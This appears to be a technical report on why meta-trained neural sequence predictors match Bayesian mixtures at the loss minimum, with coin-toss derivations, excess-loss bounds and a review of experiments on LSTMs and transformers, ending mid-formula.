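# Meta-learned sequence predictors: Bayes-optimal at the loss minimum, and what they do away from it

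## Sequence prediction, meta-training and Bayesian mixtures

A sequence predictor is a rule that gives a probability for each possible next symbol after any history of symbols. A language model, for example, gives a probability for every word fragment that could follow a stretch of text. In meta-learning, or meta-training, a neural network learns such a rule by training on sequences from many different sources, each with its own statistics. A network that reaches the lowest possible expected loss makes the same predictions as a Bayesian reasoner who knows how often each kind of source occurs in training, but not which source produced the current sequence.

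The proof covers only a network that has reached that minimum. In *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) worked out the Bayesian account in detail on the premise that training finds the minimum, which they called "a very strong assumption." Real networks stop training at some point, have limited memory, and receive inputs unlike anything in their training data. What do these networks compute instead, and does "Bayesian" still describe it in a testable sense?

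### Tasks, priors and a coin of unknown bias

A *task* is a probability distribution over sequences, P(x₁…xₙ | τ), where the parameter τ identifies the source of the sequences. The *task distribution* P(τ) gives the probability of each task in training. The predictor receives only the symbols so far, not the value of τ.

In a simple example, each task is a coin with a fixed bias τ, its probability of landing heads. Every new sequence comes from a new coin, whose bias is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, trained networks on these sequences because the correct Bayesian prediction has a simple formula, so they could compare the networks' predictions with it.

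Suppose a new coin lands heads eight times in its first ten tosses, and a predictor must give the probability of heads on the eleventh. A Bayesian predictor starts from a *prior*, the probabilities of the different biases before any toss. Here the prior is the task distribution, which is uniform from 0 to 1. The *likelihood* of a bias is the probability that a coin with that bias would produce the observed tosses. For a bias τ and a particular sequence of n tosses with h heads, the likelihood is τʰ(1 − τ)ⁿ⁻ʰ. With eight heads in ten tosses, a bias of 0.8 has a likelihood of about 0.0067 and a bias of 0.5 has one of about 0.00098. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling the result to total 1 gives the *posterior*, the probabilities of the different biases after the tosses. Because the two biases had equal prior density, the posterior density at 0.8 is about seven times that at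 0.5.

The rescaling factor matters in its own right. It is the average of the likelihood over all biases, weighted by the prior, and so it is the probability of the tosses for someone who does not know the coin. This average is the *Bayes mixture*, written ξ:

ξ(x₁…xₙ) = ∫ P(x₁…xₙ | τ) P(τ) dτ

For the uniform coin one can find its value without calculus. Picture the bias as a point thrown at random onto a line from 0 to 1, and each toss as a further random point that counts as heads if it lands to the left of the bias. All n + 1 points follow the same distribution, so the bias point is equally likely to hold any place in the order from left to right. The number of heads is then equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 and so on up to n, each with probability 1/(n + 1). The different orders of h heads and n − h tails share that probability equally, and there are n!/(h!(n − h)!) of them. Hence

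ξ(x₁…xₙ) = h!(n − h)! / (n + 1)!

The prediction for the next toss, the *posterior predictive*, is the mixture's probability for the longer sequence divided by its probability for the sequence so far:

ξ(heads | h heads in n tosses) = [(h + 1)!(n − h)!/(n + 2)!] ÷ [h!(n − h)!/(n + 1)!] = (h + 1)/(n + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession gives the probability that the next toss is heads as (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2), as if the record held one extra head and one extra tail. Eight heads in ten tosses give 9/12 = 0.75, slightly below the observed frequency of 0.8. With 80 heads in 100 tosses, the rule gives 81/102, about 0.794, which is closer to 0.8 because the two extra tosses count for less as the record grows.

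The same number comes from averaging the biases τ of all possible coins, weighted by the posterior. After eight heads in ten tosses, this posterior mean is 0.75. The two calculations are equivalent for any set of tasks. Ortega and colleagues stress that conditioning on the past turns the average into a strategy that adapts. The mixture predicts heads with probability 1/2 on the first toss, 2/3 after one head, and 3/4 after two heads. It therefore gives two heads in a row a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, whereas a fair coin would give 1/4.

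A different task distribution gives a different prior, and so a different rule for predicting from the same data. If training used only two coins, with biases 0.2 and 0.8 in equal numbers, eight heads in ten tosses would favour the 0.8 coin by 4,096 to 1, and the posterior predictive probability of heads would be 0.7999. Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, drew biases from a prior with more of its weight near 0 and 1. Under that prior, the rule adds half a head and half a tail to the counts, giving (heads + ½)/(tosses + 1), or 0.77 for the same ten tosses.

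### Scoring predictions

Training scores a predictor by its *log loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the symbol that occurred. The loss is measured in bits with base-2 logarithms and in nats with natural logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. A predictor that gives heads a probability of 0.75 loses 0.42 bits if heads comes up and 2 bits if tails does. The losses over a sequence sum to minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the whole sequence. For two heads in a row, the add-one rule loses 1 bit and then 0.585 bits. The total of 1.585 bits is minus the base-2 logarithm of 1/3, the probability the rule gave to two heads.

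Even an ideal predictor has some loss on a random coin, so the informative quantity is the *excess loss*, which is a predictor's expected log loss minus that of the Bayes mixture, on sequences from the training distribution. It is a Kullback–Leibler divergence. The divergence from P to Q, written D(P‖Q), is the average extra log loss from predicting with Q when the symbols come from P. If P gives heads probability 0.75 and Q gives it 0.5, the divergence is 0.75 × log₂(0.75/0.5) + 0.25 × log₂(0.25/0.5), or about 0.19 bits. Swapping P and Q changes it to about 0.21 bits, so the order matters. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions agree, which the proof of optimality relies on.

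### The meta-training loop

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues give the training procedure as a short loop. With the coin filled in, it runs as follows.

1. Reset the network's memory to a fixed starting state.
2. Draw a task: pick a bias τ uniformly between 0 and 1.
3. Generate data: toss a coin with that bias 100 times.
4. Run the network along the sequence. Before each toss it outputs a probability for heads; after the toss, add the log loss to a running total.
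5. Change the network's weights by a small step in the direction that lowers the total, and return to step 1.

In practice, each weight update uses a batch of sequences. In these coin experiments, each batch held 256 sequences and training ran for 1,000 steps, so each network trained on 256,000 coins.

Training does not use the bias after step 3. The loss does not refer to it, and no line of the training code contains Bayes' rule, but the data still reflect the rule. Each number of heads in the first ten tosses is equally likely, so about one sequence in eleven, or about 23,000 of the 256,000, begins with eight heads in ten. In about three quarters of those, the eleventh toss is heads. A network that gives heads a probability of 0.75 after such a beginning will have a lower loss on these sequences than one that gives any other probability. Ortega and colleagues describe such samples as implicitly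 filtered by Bayes' rule, meaning that for a system that has the past tosses but not the bias, the next toss behaves like a draw from the posterior predictive.

For a coin, training is unnecessary because the formula is one line long. For most task distributions, however, the sum over tasks has no known closed form and can't be computed in reasonable time. Meta-training replaces that calculation with curve fitting, which only requires being able to sample from the tasks. It needs a very large number of samples, and the result is only as good as the fit.

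### Weights and activations

The network learns in two ways. Over many thousands of sequences, training slowly changes its *weights*, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. The weights stop changing when training ends. Its *activations*, the intermediate numbers it computes for each input, change with every toss. A trained network's prediction moves from 0.5 before the first toss to about 0.75 after eight heads in ten without any change in its weights, and resetting its memory returns the prediction to 0.5. For language models, researchers call this kind of adaptation *in-context learning*.

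The fast kind needs a record of the earlier symbols. A recurrent network keeps this record in a memory state. At each step, it takes the latest symbol and the previous memory state, and returns a prediction and a new memory state. A transformer, the architecture of most large language models, has the earlier symbols available in its input at every step. For the coin, the Bayesian prediction needs only the counts of heads and tails, because the order of the tosses does not affect ξ. Statisticians call such a summary a *sufficient statistic*, and call sequence probabilities that do not depend on order *exchangeable*.

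Ortega and colleagues looked for these counts inside a small recurrent network of 20 LSTM cells (long short-term memory, a design with gates that control what enters and leaves memory). They trained it on sequences of ten tosses and plotted its memory states along their two main directions of variation. The states formed a lattice much like the one theory predicts, in which heads-then-tails and tails-then-heads lead to the same point. This suggests that the network tracks the counts, but the plot shows only one network. They also point out that the loss does not reward compact memory, so a network from another training run may store redundant information and still predict as well.

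A more direct test is to freeze the weights and look for learning. In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) ran this test on a game with two slot machines, each of which paid out with an unknown probability drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. An LSTM played 20,000 training games of 100 pulls each, and then 300 new games with the learning rate at zero. On average, the best five of 100 training configurations gave up less reward in the new games than Thompson sampling and UCB, two standard hand-designed methods, but more than the Bayes-optimal strategy. With its weights frozen, the network could learn about a new pair of machines only from its inputs, and without the input that reported the last reward, performance fell to chance.

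### Where the idea came from

The survey *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks* (2020) traces the idea of learning to learn back to 1987, when Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced networks that could take their own weights as input and predict changes to them. He proposed finding such networks by evolutionary search. In 1990 Neil Cotter and Peter Conwell argued that a recurrent network could learn without changing its weights if the weights encoded a learning procedure and the circulating signals stored what it had learned.

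Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell (2001) combined this with ordinary gradient training in *Learning To Learn Using Gradient Descent*. Their network received the argument of an unknown function together with the correct answer for the previous argument, and the function changed from sequence to sequence. After training, an LSTM could approximate a new quadratic function of two variables from about 35 examples. A companion paper, *Meta-Learning with Backpropagation* (Younger, Hochreiter and Conwell, 2001), distinguished meta-training from ordinary training by its data. Ordinary training draws its examples from a single function, whereas meta-training needs many examples from each of many functions. Hochreiter and colleagues briefly noted that this amounts to shifting the learner's prior. Eighteen years later, Ortega and colleagues developed that observation into a general account of sequence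 prediction.

### Three ways to fall short

Genewein, Delétang and colleagues name two conditions for a network to predict like the Bayes mixture. *Realizability* requires that some setting of the weights yields the posterior predictive. *Convergence* requires that training finds such a setting. Either condition can fail, and a network that meets both on its training distribution can still receive inputs from outside that distribution.

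A network trained for 50 steps instead of 1,000 has not converged to the loss minimum, so the optimality result does not describe what it computes. More steps may not fix this if the optimizer settles in a poor region, or if the data contain too few distinct tasks to represent the full task distribution.

Realizability fails when a network has too little capacity. To apply the add-one rule over 100 tosses, a network has to distinguish thousands of combinations of head and tail counts. A memory with only a few distinguishable states cannot do that, however long training lasts. The capacity required depends heavily on the tasks. The coin is an easy case because many histories share the same counts and therefore call for the same prediction. Ortega and colleagues note that when no two histories call for the same prediction, the number of cases to learn grows exponentially with the length of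 the sequence.

Even a network with negligible excess loss may predict poorly on unfamiliar input. When a coin's bias is drawn uniformly, 100 tosses that strictly alternate between heads and tails have a probability of about 10⁻³¹, so no realistic training run would contain them. The add-one rule gives 0.5 after this sequence, but no training example has corrected the network's prediction there. The same is true of its prediction for the thousandth toss if training sequences stopped at the hundredth. Ortega and colleagues write that for memory states and inputs that never occurred together in training, accuracy depends on how well the network generalizes.

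## Why the loss minimum is the Bayesian prediction

The proof that the best possible sequence predictor is Bayesian compares the expected loss of the Bayes mixture ξ, on the sequences that training generates, with that of any other rule ρ that gives a probability to each next symbol. It uses no facts about neural networks.

### The derivation

Ortega and colleagues start from the quantity that training tries to lower, which is the log loss averaged over tasks and over the sequences that each task produces. Write x for a whole sequence x₁…xₙ, and ρ(x) for the probability that the predictor gives it, the product of its step-by-step predictions. The expected loss is

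L(ρ) = ∫ P(τ) Σₓ P(x | τ) [−log ρ(x)] dτ

The predictor never sees τ, so the term in square brackets does not contain it. One can therefore average over the tasks first, and that average is the Bayes mixture:

L(ρ) = −Σₓ ξ(x) log ρ(x)

For two tosses of a coin whose bias is drawn uniformly, ξ gives probability 1/3 to two heads, 1/3 to two tails, and 1/6 to each mixed order. Any process that produces these four sequences at these rates gives a predictor the same expected loss. One such process starts with an urn holding one red and one black ball, and each ball drawn at random is returned with another of the same colour. The urn has no hidden bias, yet a network trained on its draws has the same loss minimum as one trained on the coin tosses.

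The next step is to subtract the loss of the mixture itself:

L(ρ) − L(ξ) = Σₓ ξ(x) log [ξ(x)/ρ(x)] = D(ξ‖ρ)

The excess loss is thus the divergence from ξ to ρ. Equivalently, Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, write the expected loss as the entropy of ξ, which no predictor can change, plus this divergence. For the two tosses, the entropy is 1.918 bits. A predictor that always gives heads a probability of 1/2 has an expected loss of 2 bits, an excess of 0.082 bits. The rule that adds half a head and half a tail to the counts, which is optimal for a different distribution of coins, has an excess of 0.025 bits here.

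It remains to show that the divergence cannot be negative. For any positive number z, ln z is at most z − 1, and the two are equal only at z = 1. Set z = ρ(x)/ξ(x) and average over the sequences that ξ can produce:

−D(ξ‖ρ) = Σₓ ξ(x) ln [ρ(x)/ξ(x)] ≤ Σₓ [ρ(x) − ξ(x)] ≤ 0

The last step holds because the probabilities in ρ sum to at most 1 over these sequences, while those in ξ sum to exactly 1. The divergence is zero only if ρ(x) = ξ(x) for every sequence that ξ can produce, so the mixture is the only minimizer.

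So far the result concerns whole sequences, while a network predicts one symbol at a time. If ρ and ξ agree on every full sequence, they also agree on every beginning of a sequence, since the probability of a beginning is the sum over its continuations. They must then agree on the ratio of the two, which is the next-symbol prediction. Writing h for the history x₁…xₙ₋₁,

ξ(xₙ | h) = ξ(x₁…xₙ)/ξ(h) = ∫ P(τ | h) P(xₙ | τ, h) dτ, where P(τ | h) = P(τ) P(h | τ)/ξ(h)

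The weights P(τ | h) are the posterior, as given by Bayes' rule. The proof uses the rule only here, to rewrite a ratio of two averages. It does not show how a network computes that ratio.

The divergence also equals the sum, over all time steps, of the average divergence between the two next-symbol predictions, with each history weighted by its probability under ξ. In the two-toss example, the predictor that always answers 1/2 is correct on the first toss but wrong on the second, where the correct prediction is 2/3 or 1/3, so its entire excess loss of 0.082 bits comes from the second toss. A large error after a rare history therefore adds little to the loss, which limits what a small excess loss can guarantee.

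"Optimal" here means best on average over the task distribution, for a predictor that does not see the task. Someone who knew each coin's bias would lose 1.443 bits on average over two tosses, against 1.918 for the mixture. If the coin is fair, always predicting 1/2 loses 2 bits while the mixture loses 2.085 on average, but the mixture makes up for this on biased coins. Similarly, in the setting of *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025), where networks predict the value of an unknown function rather than the probability of a symbol, the best prediction is the posterior mean of that value.

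### What the proof assumes

The word "realizable" has two meanings in this literature, and Ortega and colleagues use both. In Bayesian statistics, it means that the true source of the data is among the hypotheses the reasoner considers. Meta-training satisfies this condition by construction, because the tasks that generate the data are the hypotheses. The second meaning concerns what the network's weights can represent, and this condition is harder to satisfy.

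Realizability and convergence can fail separately, and Li and Teng give each failure its own error term. The representation error is the smallest divergence from ξ that any setting of the weights can achieve, and the optimization error is the additional divergence that remains after training. In *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) describe the ideal case as sufficient capacity, infinite data and perfect optimization, and write that these conditions fail in practice.

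The memory reset before each sequence is a premise too, because without it the network could carry information from one coin to the next.

The proof does not cover histories of probability zero. Suppose that the only tasks are a coin with two heads and a coin with two tails. After one head and one tail, both tasks have a likelihood of zero, so the posterior is 0/0. Training never produces this history, so a network can give any prediction after it without changing its loss. Ortega and colleagues avoid some of these technicalities by requiring every task to specify a next-symbol probability after every possible past, but the loss still does not constrain the network's predictions after histories of probability zero.

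### The minimum on a finite sample

The derivation concerns expected loss, an average over all the sequences that the tasks could produce. Real training has only a finite number of them. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, who trained networks on the outputs of random computer programs, work out what the minimizer becomes if one fixes the sample. Take J sequences and let μ̂(x) be the fraction of them that equal x. The average loss on the sample is

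−Σₓ μ̂(x) log ρ(x)

This is the earlier formula with μ̂ in place of ξ, so by the same argument the minimizer is ρ = μ̂, the empirical distribution of the sample, provided that the network can represent it. This predictor looks up the history in the training sequences and outputs how often each symbol came next.

The lookup works well for short histories. Among 256,000 sequences from uniform coins, about 517 begin with any particular order of eight heads and two tails, and the share of these with heads on the eleventh toss is typically within 0.02 of the Bayesian 0.75. It fails on long histories because most sequences of 100 tosses occur in the list once or not at all, so after a few dozen mixed tosses the lookup typically finds a single match and predicts that sequence's next toss with certainty. More than nine in ten new sequences match no training sequence in full, and on each of these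 the lookup eventually gives probability zero to a toss that occurs, which makes its loss infinite. Similarly, Li and Teng show that the divergence of a learned predictor, averaged over possible training samples, can be infinite for every finite sample size.

Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that, for their data, μ̂ approaches ξ as the number of sequences grows. If a network can represent μ̂ and training finds that representation, the network approaches ξ too. They call these assumptions "unrealistic" and say that the conclusion follows "tautologically". The assumptions are indeed unrealistic, since 100 coin tosses have about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible sequences, too many for any sample to cover by counting. To predict well after long histories, a network must make similar predictions for histories it has never seen and related ones it has seen. That tendency has to come from the network's architecture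 and training procedure, and the proof does not cover it.

The usual training loop avoids the worst of the problem by never reusing data. In the experiments of Aswadi and colleagues, for example, every training step draws a fresh batch. Each step therefore uses an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the expected loss, which ξ minimizes. A finite set of tasks is a separate limitation. If training draws unlimited fresh tosses from eight fixed coins, the loss minimum is the exact Bayesian predictor for those eight coins.

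### Networks against exact Bayesian predictors

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested whether networks come close to the minimum on 14 tasks for which they could compute the Bayesian answer. (Each of their "tasks" is what this report calls a task distribution.) Ten were prediction problems: coins under three different priors, three-sided dice under three priors, two problems with exponentially distributed observations, and two with normally distributed observations. The other four were games with two slot machines, in which the network chose which machine to play and was trained on reward instead of log loss. Every sequence had 20 steps.

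The networks had one layer of LSTM memory cells between two ordinary layers, with a width of 32 for prediction and 256 for the games. Mikulik and colleagues trained ten networks per task from different random starting weights, for 10 million steps on the prediction problems and 100 million on the games. They fed 500 sequences to both the network and the Bayesian predictor and, at every step, computed the divergence from the Bayesian prediction to the network's. The sum of these divergences over the 20 steps, averaged over sequences, estimates D(ξ‖ρ), the excess loss. For the games they compared total reward instead, because several strategies can be equally good. Mikulik and colleagues described the trained networks as "virtually indistinguishable" from the Bayesian solution on both measures.

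A close match in predictions doesn't show which prior the network has acquired. Aswadi and colleagues point out that a next-symbol prediction reveals only an average over the posterior, and that different posteriors can have the same average. Before the first toss, a predictor that assumes the coin's bias was drawn uniformly and one that is certain the coin is fair both give heads a probability of 1/2. After one head, the first predictor raises this to 2/3 while the second stays at 1/2, so the objection is much weaker against a comparison over whole sequences, such as that of Mikulik and colleagues.

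Aswadi and colleagues also measured the prior more directly. They let a transformer trained on uniform coins generate long sequences from its own predictions, and recorded the fraction of heads in each. If the network behaves like the mixture, each run settles on some frequency, as if its flips came from a single coin, and the distribution of these frequencies is the network's prior. When the runs started from nothing, the frequencies were spread roughly uniformly from 0 to 1. When they started from a record of 5 heads and 27 tails, the frequencies closely followed the exact posterior. The method assumes that the network's sequence probabilities are at least approximately exchangeable in the long run, which is hard to verify for a trained transformer. Still, both distributions would be unlikely to match the theory if the network were far from the mixture.

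### Comparing internal states

Ortega and colleagues had found signs of head and tail counts in the memory of one small network. Mikulik and colleagues tested more systematically whether a network's memory tracks what a Bayesian predictor would need, using the notion of simulation from theoretical computer science. A recurrent network with frozen weights is a *state machine*: each input moves its memory from one state to another, and it produces an output. The Bayesian coin predictor is also a state machine, whose states are pairs of head and tail counts. Machine M *simulates* machine N if we can match every state of N to a state of M with the same output, so that the same input always takes matched states to matched states. Two machines are *computationally equivalent* if each simulates the other.

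A coin-flip example shows why the relation may hold in only one direction. The Bayesian machine is in the same state, one head and one tail, after heads-tails and after tails-heads. Suppose a network's state also depends on the order, so it is in state A after the first sequence and state B after the second, but it makes the same predictions from both. Mapping both A and B to the one-head-one-tail state translates the network into the Bayesian machine. No mapping works in reverse, because it would have to send that single state to both A and B.

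Network states are lists of real numbers that never match exactly, so the test is approximate. Mikulik and colleagues compressed the network's memory to as many dimensions as the Bayesian statistics have, and trained a second, small neural network to translate states of one machine into states of the other. On 500 new sequences, they measured how far the translated states were from the true ones, and how much the outputs changed when the receiving machine continued from a translated state.

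The Bayesian machine simulated the trained networks with small errors in both states and outputs. When the networks simulated the Bayesian machine, the output errors were often not negligible. Mikulik and colleagues attribute this to networks keeping more information than they need, such as the order of the tosses. That fits the theory, since the loss does not reward compact memory. The procedure may also have contributed. The compression kept 88 to 97 percent of the variance in the trained networks' memory, and when the researchers placed a Bayesian state into a network, they set the dimensions dropped by the compression to their average values. If a network uses those dimensions for its predictions, this would produce wrong outputs for reasons unrelated to toss order.

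The direction of translation that succeeded also calls for caution. In the slot-machine games, even untrained networks had small state errors. A large random network tends to send every input history to a distinct memory state, which preserves the whole history in a form that a translator can decode. In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), one reviewer doubted the structural result for a related reason, which was that the translator is itself a capable neural network and might be responsible for the match. Output errors are better evidence, because low state errors alone do not distinguish a trained network from a random one.

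*Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) applied the same test to a wider range of decision problems, including slot machines whose payout rates change over time. Networks trained on reward alone could act optimally while their internal states matched the Bayesian ones poorly, which confirms that optimal behaviour does not determine the internal representation. The match improved in both directions when a separate module learned to predict upcoming observations and rewards, and the decision network used that module's summary. The module also had a penalty that regularized its summary, so prediction alone may not explain the gain.

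### Coins that switch bias

Genewein, Delétang and colleagues gave networks a much harder problem than the fixed coin by letting the bias change at unannounced times. Each sequence had 256 tosses, divided into segments with newly drawn biases. The total numbers of heads and tails are no longer enough to compute the Bayesian prediction. After ten heads followed by ten tails, a predictor that pools all the tosses gives tails a probability of 1/2, while one that allows for switches gives tails a probability well above 1/2, because the bias probably changed after the tenth toss. The exact Bayesian prediction must average over every way of dividing the sequence into segments, and for 256 tosses there are 2²⁵⁵ ways.

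For certain distributions of switching times, statisticians have found algorithms that compute this average efficiently. Genewein, Delétang and colleagues used two of them for comparison. Partition Tree Weighting (PTW) assumes that a switch occurs at the midpoint of the sequence with probability 1/2, then at the midpoint of each resulting half with probability 1/2, and so on. LIN allows a switch at any point and assumes that a switch becomes less likely the longer a segment has lasted. The researchers generated training data from each algorithm's assumptions, so that the algorithm was the exact Bayes mixture for those data. They trained simple recurrent networks, LSTMs, versions of both with an added memory stack, and transformers, with ten random starts for each. They then tested the networks on 10,000 new sequences.

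Each predictor's score was its *regret*, the extra log loss it had compared with an imaginary predictor that knows the switching times and the biases. Subtracting the exact Bayesian algorithm's regret from a network's regret gives the network's excess loss, because the imaginary predictor's loss cancels. On the LIN data, every type of network matched the Bayesian algorithm almost exactly from every random start. On the PTW data, the best run of each type came close to the optimum, except for the simple recurrent network, whose error was slightly larger. Judging by the median runs, some types trained less reliably than others. When switches came at fixed intervals, the networks learned the schedule and did as well as a predictor that is told when each switch happens.

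Because ξ is the only minimizer, a network that reaches the Bayesian loss must also match the Bayesian predictions on likely histories. The scores therefore show that several standard architectures can represent a complicated Bayesian calculation and that ordinary gradient training can find it. The evidence is partly selective, because Genewein, Delétang and colleagues chose each network's size and design by its regret in preliminary runs, and the main comparison uses the best of ten starts.

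They also trained networks on segments whose lengths came from a uniform distribution, for which they knew of no exact Bayesian algorithm. These networks had lower regret than LIN, whose assumptions do not fit such data. Without an exact algorithm, however, nobody can check how far the networks are from the minimum.

### An unsurprising result?

Another NeurIPS reviewer found the basic result less striking than Mikulik and colleagues did. This reviewer argued that training will of course work if the family of possible networks includes the optimal strategy and training rewards the network for approaching it. The reviewer was surprised instead by the "eye-watering" number of training runs needed to fit such simple functions. A further reviewer asked why anyone would expect these systems not to be Bayes-optimal on such simple problems, and wanted alternative hypotheses that the experiments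 could rule out.

The objection is right that, given realizability and convergence, the conclusion follows by algebra, and no experiment could add to it or refute it. But whether particular networks and optimizers meet those two conditions is an empirical question. A recurrent network might have been unable to keep accurate counts, or training might have settled on a crude rule such as following the last few tosses. The experiments show that neither happened on simple tasks or on the switching coins, where a specialist needs some ingenuity to derive the Bayesian calculation.

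It is harder to judge how far the finding extends, because researchers can check for Bayes-optimality only where they can compute the Bayesian answer. This favours tasks with compact statistics, which are plausibly also the tasks that networks learn most easily. Genewein, Delétang and colleagues say that extending their results to more complex sources is speculative. Mikulik and colleagues acknowledge that realizability or convergence may fail in more complex cases, and write that "further study is needed to understand the kind of suboptimal solutions" that meta-learning produces there.

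## What a small excess loss guarantees

The networks in these experiments came close to the Bayesian loss but did not reach it. The remaining excess loss, ε = D(ξ‖ρ), is summed over a whole sequence and measured in nats. A small ε limits only an average of the network's errors, so the network can still predict badly in some places.

### Dividing the loss among time steps

The excess loss is a sum over time steps, as in the two-toss example. To derive the sum, write hₜ for the history before step t and split the logarithm of ξ(x)/ρ(x) into one term per step:

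ln [ξ(x)/ρ(x)] = Σₜ ln [ξ(xₜ | hₜ)/ρ(xₜ | hₜ)]

Now average both sides over sequences from ξ. The left side becomes ε. On the right, average each term first over the next symbol, with the history held fixed, and then over histories. The first average is the divergence from the Bayesian prediction to the network's prediction after that history. Call it d(hₜ). Then, with E_ξ for the average over histories from ξ,

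ε = Σₜ E_ξ[d(hₜ)]

No d(hₜ) is negative, so a good prediction at one step cannot offset a bad one at another.

Pinsker's inequality turns these divergences into bounds on the errors in probability. If the Bayesian probability of heads is p and the network's is q, the divergence d is at least 2(p − q)². With p fixed, the derivative of d − 2(p − q)² with respect to q is (q − p)[1/(q(1 − q)) − 4]. Since q(1 − q) is at most 1/4, the bracket is never negative, so the difference falls until q reaches p, where it is zero, and rises afterwards. For larger alphabets, Hutter's *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction* gives the general form, in which the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities sum to at most √(2d).

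For ε = 0.01 nats and sequences of 100 tosses, the mean squared error per prediction is at most 0.01/200, so the root-mean-square error is at most about 0.007. But if all of the error falls on one toss, the root-mean-square error there can reach 0.07. The network can be wrong by more than 0.1 on an average of at most one toss in every two sequences.

*Learning Source Structure* (Feder and Urbanke, 2026) measured these divergences for a two-layer transformer trained on coins with uniformly drawn biases. The average over 256 predictions was 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ bits per toss, so by Pinsker's inequality the root-mean-square error was at most about 0.002. Comparing the two predictors' losses on the same tosses gave a much noisier estimate of the excess loss, −0.0002 ± 0.0014 bits per sequence, whose central value is negative even though the true excess cannot be.

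They also tried a much harder source with 16 symbols. Each symbol stood for a pair of hidden values, and each value followed its own Markov chain, a process in which the next value depends only on the current one. A table matched pairs to symbols, and every sequence had a new table. The exact Bayesian predictor averages over 259,459,200 tables. In the better of two runs, an eight-layer transformer's loss was only 0.0018 bits above the Bayesian loss on the last of 1,024 predictions, but 8.5 bits above it over the whole sequence. The gap was wider in the middle, at 0.022 bits after 256 symbols. Feder and Urbanke suggest that the average over tables is hardest to imitate there because the posterior is no longer flat but has not yet settled on one table.

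### The bound for a single task

So far the averages run over all tasks. Suppose that one task τ has prior weight w. The Bayes mixture is a sum of non-negative terms, one of which is w times that task's probability, so for every history h

ξ(h) ≥ w P(h | τ)

A history that the task produces with probability 0.2 therefore has a probability of at least 0.2w in training. Since no d(h) is negative, averaging over the task's own histories can raise the summed divergence by a factor of 1/w at most:

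Σₜ E_τ[d(hₜ)] ≤ (1/w) Σₜ E_ξ[d(hₜ)] = ε/w

With ε = 0.01 nats, a task of weight 0.5 has a summed divergence of at most 0.02 nats, so the root-mean-square error on the task over 100 tosses is at most 0.01. For a task of weight 0.001, the bound is 10 nats, which constrains the predictor very little. If the Bayesian probability of heads is 0.9, predicting 0.1 gives a divergence of 1.76 nats, so the predictor could make this error five times in every sequence from the task and stay within the bound.

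A simple predictor comes close to this limit. Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 training sequences come from a fair coin and one comes from a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, with 50 tosses in each sequence. A predictor that always answers 1/2 has an excess loss of about 0.0105 nats. On the rare coin, however, the Bayesian prediction typically gets close to 0.9 within about 25 tosses, and the constant answer is then wrong by 0.4 on every remaining toss. The summed divergence on that coin is about 9.6 nats, against a bound of 10.5. This failure adds little to the average loss because it occurs in one sequence in a thousand.

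A task's rarity weakens the guarantee for an approximate predictor in proportion to 1/w, but it matters far less for the exact mixture. From the same inequality, Hutter shows that the summed divergence from the task's true probabilities to the mixture's predictions is at most ln(1/w), however long the sequence. For w = 0.001, the mixture therefore loses at most 6.9 nats in total from having to identify the task. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) has a similar logarithm in its bound on the error of task selection, with the prior density at the true task in place of w.

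When the prior is continuous, each exact bias has weight zero, so the single-task bound sets no limit on the divergence for any one coin. It still limits the average over a range of biases. Under a uniform prior, the biases between 0.85 and 0.95 have a combined weight of 0.1, so the summed divergence averaged over coins in that range is at most 10ε. The average over a narrower group of coins within the range can be higher.

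The bound is on the distance between two sets of predictions, which is different from the extra loss on a task. A predictor can be far from Bayesian and still have a lower loss than the mixture on one task, as a predictor that always answers 1/2 does on a fair coin.

Whether trained networks make their largest errors on rare histories is a separate, empirical question. Feder and Urbanke expect networks to learn rarely produced combinations of counts last. On one of their 64-symbol sources, training eight-layer models for twice as long still lowered the loss after 1,024 symbols in every setting they tested. They regard this result as consistent with their expectation but not proof of it.

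### What squared error leaves open

Many studies of in-context learning train networks to predict a number, with squared error as the loss. This loss constrains only the posterior mean. That is enough to predict the next toss of a coin, with heads coded as 1 and tails as 0, because the mean is the probability of heads. For other quantities, the lack of constraint on the rest of the posterior can matter a great deal.

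In the experiments in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, by Tomoya Wakayama and Taiji Suzuki, for example, each task is a function of five inputs, drawn from one of two equally common families. In the first, the output is a weighted sum of the inputs, with weights scattered around 3. In the second, the inputs first pass through the function tanh, which maps them to between −1 and 1, and the weights are scattered around −3. When all five inputs equal 1, the output is probably near 15 or near −11.4. With no examples, the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the midpoint, about 1.8, which neither family is likely to produce. A network that outputs 1.8 matches the Bayesian mean, but so would a network built on the assumption that the value is certainly 1.8.

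### The gap between a transformer and the Bayes predictor

These bounds don't determine how large ε will be after training. Wakayama and Suzuki study this for squared error. Their network receives a prompt of example inputs and noisy outputs, followed by a new input, and predicts the function's value there. Let B be the posterior mean of that value and M the network's prediction. The expected squared error, given the prompt, is the posterior variance plus (M − B)², since the cross term averages to zero when B is the posterior mean. The second term, averaged over prompts, is the *Bayes gap*. It corresponds to the excess loss and is the only part that training can reduce. More examples in the prompt reduce the posterior variance on average.

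Their main theorem limits the expected Bayes gap after training on N prompts with up to p examples each. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the limit is

m^(−2α/d) + m/(pN) + 1/N

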